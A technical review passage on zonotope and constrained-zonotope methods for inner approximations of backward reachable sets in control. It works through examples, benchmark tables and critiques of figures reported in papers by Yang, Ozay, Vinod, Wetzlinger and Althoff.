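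### A loss in the second step

Subtracting the enclosure is always exact for ordinary zonotopes, where only the enclosure itself loses volume, but with constrained zonotopes the subtraction can lose volume too. Yang and colleagues give an example with generators (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.8), the equation −θ₁ + θ₂ + 0.3θ₃ + θ₄ = 1, and an enclosure with all four factors equal to 0.2. The true difference has an area of about 0.985, but the subtraction step returns a set of area 0.940, a loss of nearly 5 per cent.

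The loss arises because one point can have several sets of multipliers. Here, adding any multiple of (0.1, 0.8, 1, −1) to the multipliers changes neither the point nor the left side of the equation. A point belongs to the true difference if, for each disturbance, some choice of multipliers works, but the formula requires one choice that leaves room for all disturbances at once. The second step is exact if no non-zero vector can be added to the multipliers without changing the point or the left side of the equation.

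The second step can return an empty set even when the true difference is not empty. To prevent this where possible, Yang and colleagues add a constraint to the linear program requiring that some θ with |θᵢ| ≤ 1 − σᵢ satisfy Aθ = b.

### Nonlinear systems

The 2022 paper also covers systems of the form x(t+1) = f(x, u) + w, where f is a smooth nonlinear function. At each backward step it replaces f with a linear approximation around a point and treats the approximation error as a further disturbance. If a zonotope L contains all possible errors, subtracting L ⊕ W instead of W preserves the guarantee. Finding L is difficult because the error depends on the set of starting states, which the step has yet to compute.

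The scaling method estimates a bound on the linearisation error and then checks it. It first computes a provisional set without the error, linearises again at the centre of that set (taken together with the controls) and bounds the error over it. It then computes the backward set with this bound. If the error over the new set exceeds the bound, the method enlarges the bound and recomputes the set. A larger bound makes the set smaller, which reduces the error.

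Consider the system x(t+1) = x + 0.1x² + u, with controls of size at most 0.5, the target [−1, 1] and no disturbance. The linear approximation around zero is x + u, which gives the provisional set [−1.5, 1.5]. On this set, the error 0.1x² lies between 0 and 0.225. Subtracting this range from the target leaves [−1, 0.775], and allowing for the control widens that to [−1.5, 1.275]. The error on this new set is still at most 0.225, so the set is a valid inner approximation. The true set consists of two separate intervals, roughly [−1.84, 1.32] and [−11.32, −8.16]. The scaling method always returns a single convex set, so it cannot include both intervals.

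The splitting method fixes the error bound in advance. If the error exceeds this bound, the method splits the target set into two smaller sets by halving one generator, and handles each separately. The splitting ends after finitely many steps if f is twice continuously differentiable, because the error shrinks as the sets get smaller. The result is a union of constrained zonotopes. This union need not be convex and can extend around both sides of an obstacle.

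Splitting a set also causes losses, because the method subtracts the disturbance and the error bound from every piece. Subtracting a disturbance of up to 0.2 in either direction from [−1, 1] leaves [−0.8, 0.8], but subtracting it from [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately leaves a gap between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding a control range of [−0.5, 0.5] would close the gap, while [−0.1, 0.1] would only narrow it. The two halves of a constrained zonotope can overlap, which reduces the problem. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the implementation keeps only a selection spread evenly over the union.

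Yang and colleagues recommend scaling for long horizons when the allowed states form a convex set. Splitting suits problems with obstacles, and it can also give larger sets than scaling does when the horizon is short and the allowed states are convex.

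## Speed and accuracy in tests, 2021 to 2026

### Single subtractions

Yang and Ozay first tested the Minkowski difference on its own. They generated about 2,000 random cases in up to ten dimensions, each consisting of a zonotope, a box of disturbances and a square matrix E. They then approximated each difference on a laptop using three methods: their corner-based linear program, Althoff's face-based method, and one they had built from Sadraddini and Tedrake's containment test.

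Althoff's method slowed down steeply as the dimension and the order rose, and it did not finish any of the higher-order cases within hours. The corner-based program handled high orders well but slowed down with dimension, as the number of corners grew. The alternative hardly slowed down, which Yang and Ozay found somewhat surprising. In the largest cases, with ten dimensions and 100 generators, its program has about a tenth as many unknowns. So for a single subtraction in high dimensions, their main method was slower than the alternative they had built for comparison.

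They also compared the sizes of the results. For each case, they divided the volume from the other method by the volume from the corner-based program and took the n-th root, where n is the dimension.

| Size relative to the corner-based program | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Cases between 0.95 and 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff's method | 1.0017 | 0.9900 | 1.3856 | 98.83% |
| Containment-based alternative | 0.9678 | 0.8372 | 1.7498 | 95.10% |

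The root makes the methods look closer than they are. In ten dimensions, a ratio of 0.95 means 40 per cent less volume and a ratio of 1.05 means 63 per cent more. The highest ratio for the alternative, 1.75, would mean three times the area even in the plane, so the corner-based program sometimes gives away a lot. A high ratio for Althoff's method is harder to interpret, because its result may extend outside the true difference. (The paper also gives standard deviations of 0.0577 and 0.1891, but these are too large to fit the other figures. With the mean, range and share in the table, the second could be at most about 0.13.)

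None of these ratios compares a result with the true difference. They are also unlikely to cover the largest cases, because computing the exact volume of a zonotope with 100 generators in ten dimensions requires summing about 17 trillion determinants.

To test order reduction, Yang and Ozay lowered the order of each of 29,000 random zonotopes by one, which removes as many generators as there are dimensions. The computing time grew modestly with dimension and order. The volume ratio was close to one when the original order was above three, and it rose with the order because more generators offer more pairs to merge. They could measure volumes only in the lower dimensions.

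### Aircraft and a ten-dimensional system

The next tests ran the whole recursion on two linearised aircraft models, each with six states and disturbances acting on all of them. One model describes sideways motion, controlled by the ailerons and rudder, and the other describes speed, pitch and altitude, controlled by the elevator and throttle.

The computation stalled at the third step with either the exact difference from MPT3 or the approximate one from CORA, Althoff's Matlab toolbox for reachability analysis. Both of Yang and Ozay's linear programs reached at least step 39, where order reduction began. They took similar times with order reduction. Without it, the containment-based alternative slowed down faster, the reverse of the random cases. The program sizes explain this, since the disturbance box has only 64 corners while the list of generators keeps growing.

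To test the effect of repeated order reduction, Yang and Ozay compared sets reduced at every step with sets reduced only after the recursion finished. The volumes were close, so the losses from reduction do not seem to build up much. The comparison doesn't show how much of the true backward reachable set either one misses. The companion outer approximation could have bounded that gap, but they report no results from it.

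The last example in the 2021 paper has ten states. Six are the positions and speeds of a point moving in three dimensions, which the controller can accelerate by up to 0.5 along each axis. The other four disturb the motion, and the controller cannot influence them. In the target set, each position is between 9.5 and 10.5 and every other state is between −0.5 and 0.5. Yang and Ozay computed a 50-step backward reachable set with half-second steps. In a simulation with random disturbances, the controller brought the system from a random state in that set to the target.

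A single run shows that the controller works in practice, but it is weak evidence about the worst case, because random disturbances tend to cancel out. The bounds stated in the paper are also inconsistent with the test. The last two states oscillate with almost no damping, and a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on each. These disturbances can shift the pair by about 0.048 in any direction in one step, so an adversary can shift it by about 2.4 over 50 steps. The target allows only 0.5 on either side, and no control can make up the difference. With these bounds the true backward reachable set would be empty after at most ten steps, so the test must have used smaller disturbances or a larger target than the paper states.

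### Constrained zonotopes against grids

Yang and colleagues ran their 2022 tests on a laptop in Matlab and compared the results with a Matlab implementation of the Hamilton-Jacobi method.

| Example | States | Steps | Constrained zonotopes | Hamilton-Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, convex constraint | 2 | 100 | 56.1 s | 45.2 s |
| Linear system, obstacles | 10 | 10 | 226.7 s (splitting) | out of memory |
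| Car, convex constraint | 3 | 25 | 478.9 s (splitting) | out of memory |
| Car, convex constraint | 3 | 400 | 2,821.3 s (scaling) | out of memory |
| Car, obstacles | 3 | 20 | 1,564.1 s (splitting) | 4,521.6 s |
| Water tanks, obstacle | 10 | 340 | 951.6 s (splitting) | out of memory |

The two-dimensional example is the only one in which Ozay and her coauthors could compare the result with the exact set. The target is a square of area 1, and two linear constraints limit the allowed states. By sampling points, they estimated an area of 37.079 for the exact set and 28.343 for the constrained zonotopes, or 76 per cent of the exact area. For the 2021 method, they scaled the generators down at each step to satisfy the constraints. This gave an area of 7.810, and the sets vanished before step 100, because symmetric sets fit one-sided constraints poorly.

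The Hamilton-Jacobi method gave an area of only 2.817, and its set stopped expanding after 20 steps. The area was so far below the exact value that the cause was probably the grid or other settings in this run, not the method itself. In two dimensions a fine grid takes little memory. A grid with 1,000 points per axis has only a million points, fewer than the grid Yang and colleagues used for the car.

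The printed data contain another error. The stated disturbance removes about 0.2 from each side of the set at every step, and the control adds almost nothing back in the first coordinate. The exact set, starting from a square of half-width 0.5, would therefore be empty at the third step. A factor is probably missing, since the printed matrix corresponds to a disturbance of size 1 applied for 0.2 time units.

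The car example tests the nonlinear methods. The state is the car's position and heading, and the controls are its speed and rate of turn. The equations include no disturbance, so the methods subtract only the linearisation error. With obstacles, splitting took about a third as long as the Hamilton-Jacobi method, which used a grid of 201 × 201 × 101 points. But splitting found a set with a volume of only 0.1608, compared with 0.3422 for the Hamilton-Jacobi method. The two sets share a volume of 0.1504, so about 6 per cent of the smaller set lies outside the larger one. The splitting method guarantees that those states reach the target, so the Hamilton-Jacobi method missed them. In position alone, the sets are much closer in size, at 0.7070 and 0.7326.

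Without obstacles, scaling took about 7 seconds per step and reached 400 steps. Splitting took about 19 seconds per step and had difficulty going beyond 25 steps, because the number of pieces kept growing and there were no obstacles to remove any. The Hamilton-Jacobi method ran out of memory even though this system has only three states. The size of the region is a likely reason, since the car can travel 32 units of length in 400 steps, compared with 1.6 in the 20 steps of the other test.

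Both ten-dimensional examples ran in minutes. The linear one is the 2021 system with a different target and shorter steps, ten of which cover one second. The nonlinear one is a row of ten water tanks, each draining into the next, with one controlled inflow into the first. Its backward reachable sets extend around both sides of an obstacle.

These two examples leave the accuracy of the methods unclear, because Yang and colleagues gave no volumes and drew only projections of the smallest boxes around the sets. In the linear example, the boxes for constrained zonotopes were larger than those for ordinary zonotopes. But boxes are a poor guide to volume in ten dimensions, because a set that touches every face of its box can fill less than one part in three million of it.

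### Replacing the linear program with a formula

Vinod and colleagues, at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, kept the two-step structure of the 2022 method but changed how it encloses the disturbance. Among the matrices Γ that satisfy its constraints, the 2022 program picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values. Vinod and colleagues keep the equations for Γ but minimise the sum of squares instead, and they drop the limit on the row sums. This turns the problem into least squares, which has an explicit solution:

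Γ = M⁺N, with M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

M is the set's generator matrix G stacked on top of its constraint matrix A, and N is the disturbance's generator matrix G′ stacked on top of zeros. The formula requires the rows of M to be linearly independent. Deleting redundant equations achieves this for any set with a non-empty interior.

The second step and its guarantee are unchanged. If a row sum exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, although a different Γ might have worked. Yang and colleagues had suggested the same shortcut in a 2022 remark, for cases where the least-squares solution satisfies the row limits. Vinod and colleagues also extended the method to other symmetric disturbance sets. For an ellipsoid, the length of each row replaces the sum of its absolute values.

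Least squares favours many small entries over a few large ones, so it tends to spread the disturbance over all the generators. In the 2021 cart example, the linear program left the generator (1, 1) unchanged and got the exact area of 21. The least-squares formula shortens the other two generators by the same amount, but also shortens (1, 1) by a sixth, which leaves an area of 19.

Vinod and colleagues compared their formula with the 2022 method in two dimensions, where MPT3 can compute the exact set. In the first two tests, the disturbance was a disc or an ellipse. The 2022 method cannot handle these shapes, so both methods used a zonotope enclosing the disturbance.

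| Test | Formula | Linear program | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, 20 steps | 70% of exact area, 0.010 s | 67%, 1.594 s | 2.044 s |
| Ellipse, 20 steps | 37%, 0.014 s | 22%, 1.520 s | 2.958 s |
| Box, 100 steps | 89%, 0.090 s | 92%, 10.192 s | 110.661 s |

The formula was more than 100 times faster in all three tests. It also gave larger sets in two of them, which is possible because neither method maximises area directly. When it was given the disc or ellipse itself instead of an enclosing zonotope, the formula covered 97 and 77 per cent of the exact area, so most of the loss in those tests came from the enclosure. In problems this small, part of the time difference may come from setting up a new linear program at every step.

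The third test closely follows the two-dimensional example from 2022, with a disturbance of 0.01 in place of the impossible printed value. The linear program covered 92 per cent of the exact area, compared with 76 per cent in the original paper. This result, from researchers promoting a competing method, is evidence that the two-step method can stay accurate over 100 steps.

The high-dimensional tests used a chain of masses connected by springs, with a control and a disturbance acting on each mass. With the formula, computing a 20-step set for 100 states took 12.52 seconds and a 40-step set took 126.53 seconds. The 2022 method took 649.74 seconds for 20 steps with 40 states. MPT3 worked up to 14 states before it ran into numerical problems, although it had stalled at the third step of the six-dimensional aircraft models. Its limits evidently depend heavily on the example, so any speed-up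 measured against it does too.

The chain is an easy test of accuracy because the disturbance is a thousandth of the size of the control, so even a crude subtraction would lose little volume. Vinod and colleagues report no volumes for it. The descriptions of the sets also become large, with 730 generators and 620 equations for ten states and 20 steps.

Vinod and colleagues' main application is a spacecraft approaching the Gateway, a proposed space station in orbit around the Moon. Throughout the approach, the spacecraft must be able to stay clear of the station for six hours if its main thrusters fail, despite noisy measurements and only a tenth of its normal control. Planning one simulated approach required 385 six-dimensional backward reachable sets of 18 steps each, which took 7.53 seconds to compute. The spacecraft reached its target point, half a kilometre from the station, in 200 minutes.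 The team also simulated a failure at each step, with disturbances chosen to push the spacecraft towards the station, and it stayed outside the forbidden zone every time.

### Continuous time with a fixed plan

Wetzlinger and Althoff work in continuous time and report results for systems with well over a hundred state variables. Their method is fast partly because they solve a different problem. In their definition, a state belongs to the set if one input trajectory, fixed in advance, drives it to the target under every possible disturbance, whereas in Yang and Ozay's recursion the controller may respond to each new state.

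With a fixed plan, the set at time t before the target is

e^(−At)((X ⊖ W(t)) ⊕ −U(t)),

where X is the target and W(t) and U(t) collect the effects that the disturbance and the control can have over the whole period. All the subtraction happens at once, and it happens while the target is still a list of inequalities, for which subtraction is exact and fast. The result then becomes a constrained zonotope, and adding the control is easy. The step-by-step recursion has no such luck, because it adds a control after every subtraction and then no longer has the inequalities it would need for the next one.

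The drawback is that disturbances accumulate without correction, as in the 2019 method of Mitchell and colleagues. In a continuous version of the one-dimensional example, the control can move the state at a rate of up to 0.5, the disturbance can move it at up to 0.2, and the target is [−1, 1]. Up to t = 5, the fixed-plan and feedback sets are the same, growing to [−2.5, 2.5]. After that, the fixed-plan set is empty because the accumulated disturbance is wider than the target, while the feedback set keeps growing.

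A lemma in the 2021 paper, which credits it to earlier work, states that (S₁ ⊖ S₃) ⊕ S₂ always lies inside (S₁ ⊕ S₂) ⊖ S₃. Doing every subtraction before any addition can therefore shrink the result but never enlarge it, so a fixed-plan set is a valid inner approximation of the feedback set, though sometimes a very small one. Wetzlinger and Althoff use the lemma to compute an inner approximation of the states that cannot avoid an unsafe target. In that problem the addition comes first, and reordering lets them avoid adding a zonotope to a set described by inequalities.

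Ozay and her coauthors compared their method with a Python implementation of the Hamilton-Jacobi method on a pursuit game with four states. Their inner approximation took 0.12 seconds. The grid method took 2.4 seconds with 15 points per axis and 194 seconds with 35, and the results were similar. The grid method's inner approximation also widened as the grid became finer, which is further reason to distrust the small Hamilton-Jacobi area in the two-dimensional test from 2022. The zonotope method's computing time grows at most as the number of states to the power 4.5, provided that the descriptions of the target, control and disturbance grow only in proportion to the number of states. More time steps improve accuracy, and each extra step takes only cubic time.
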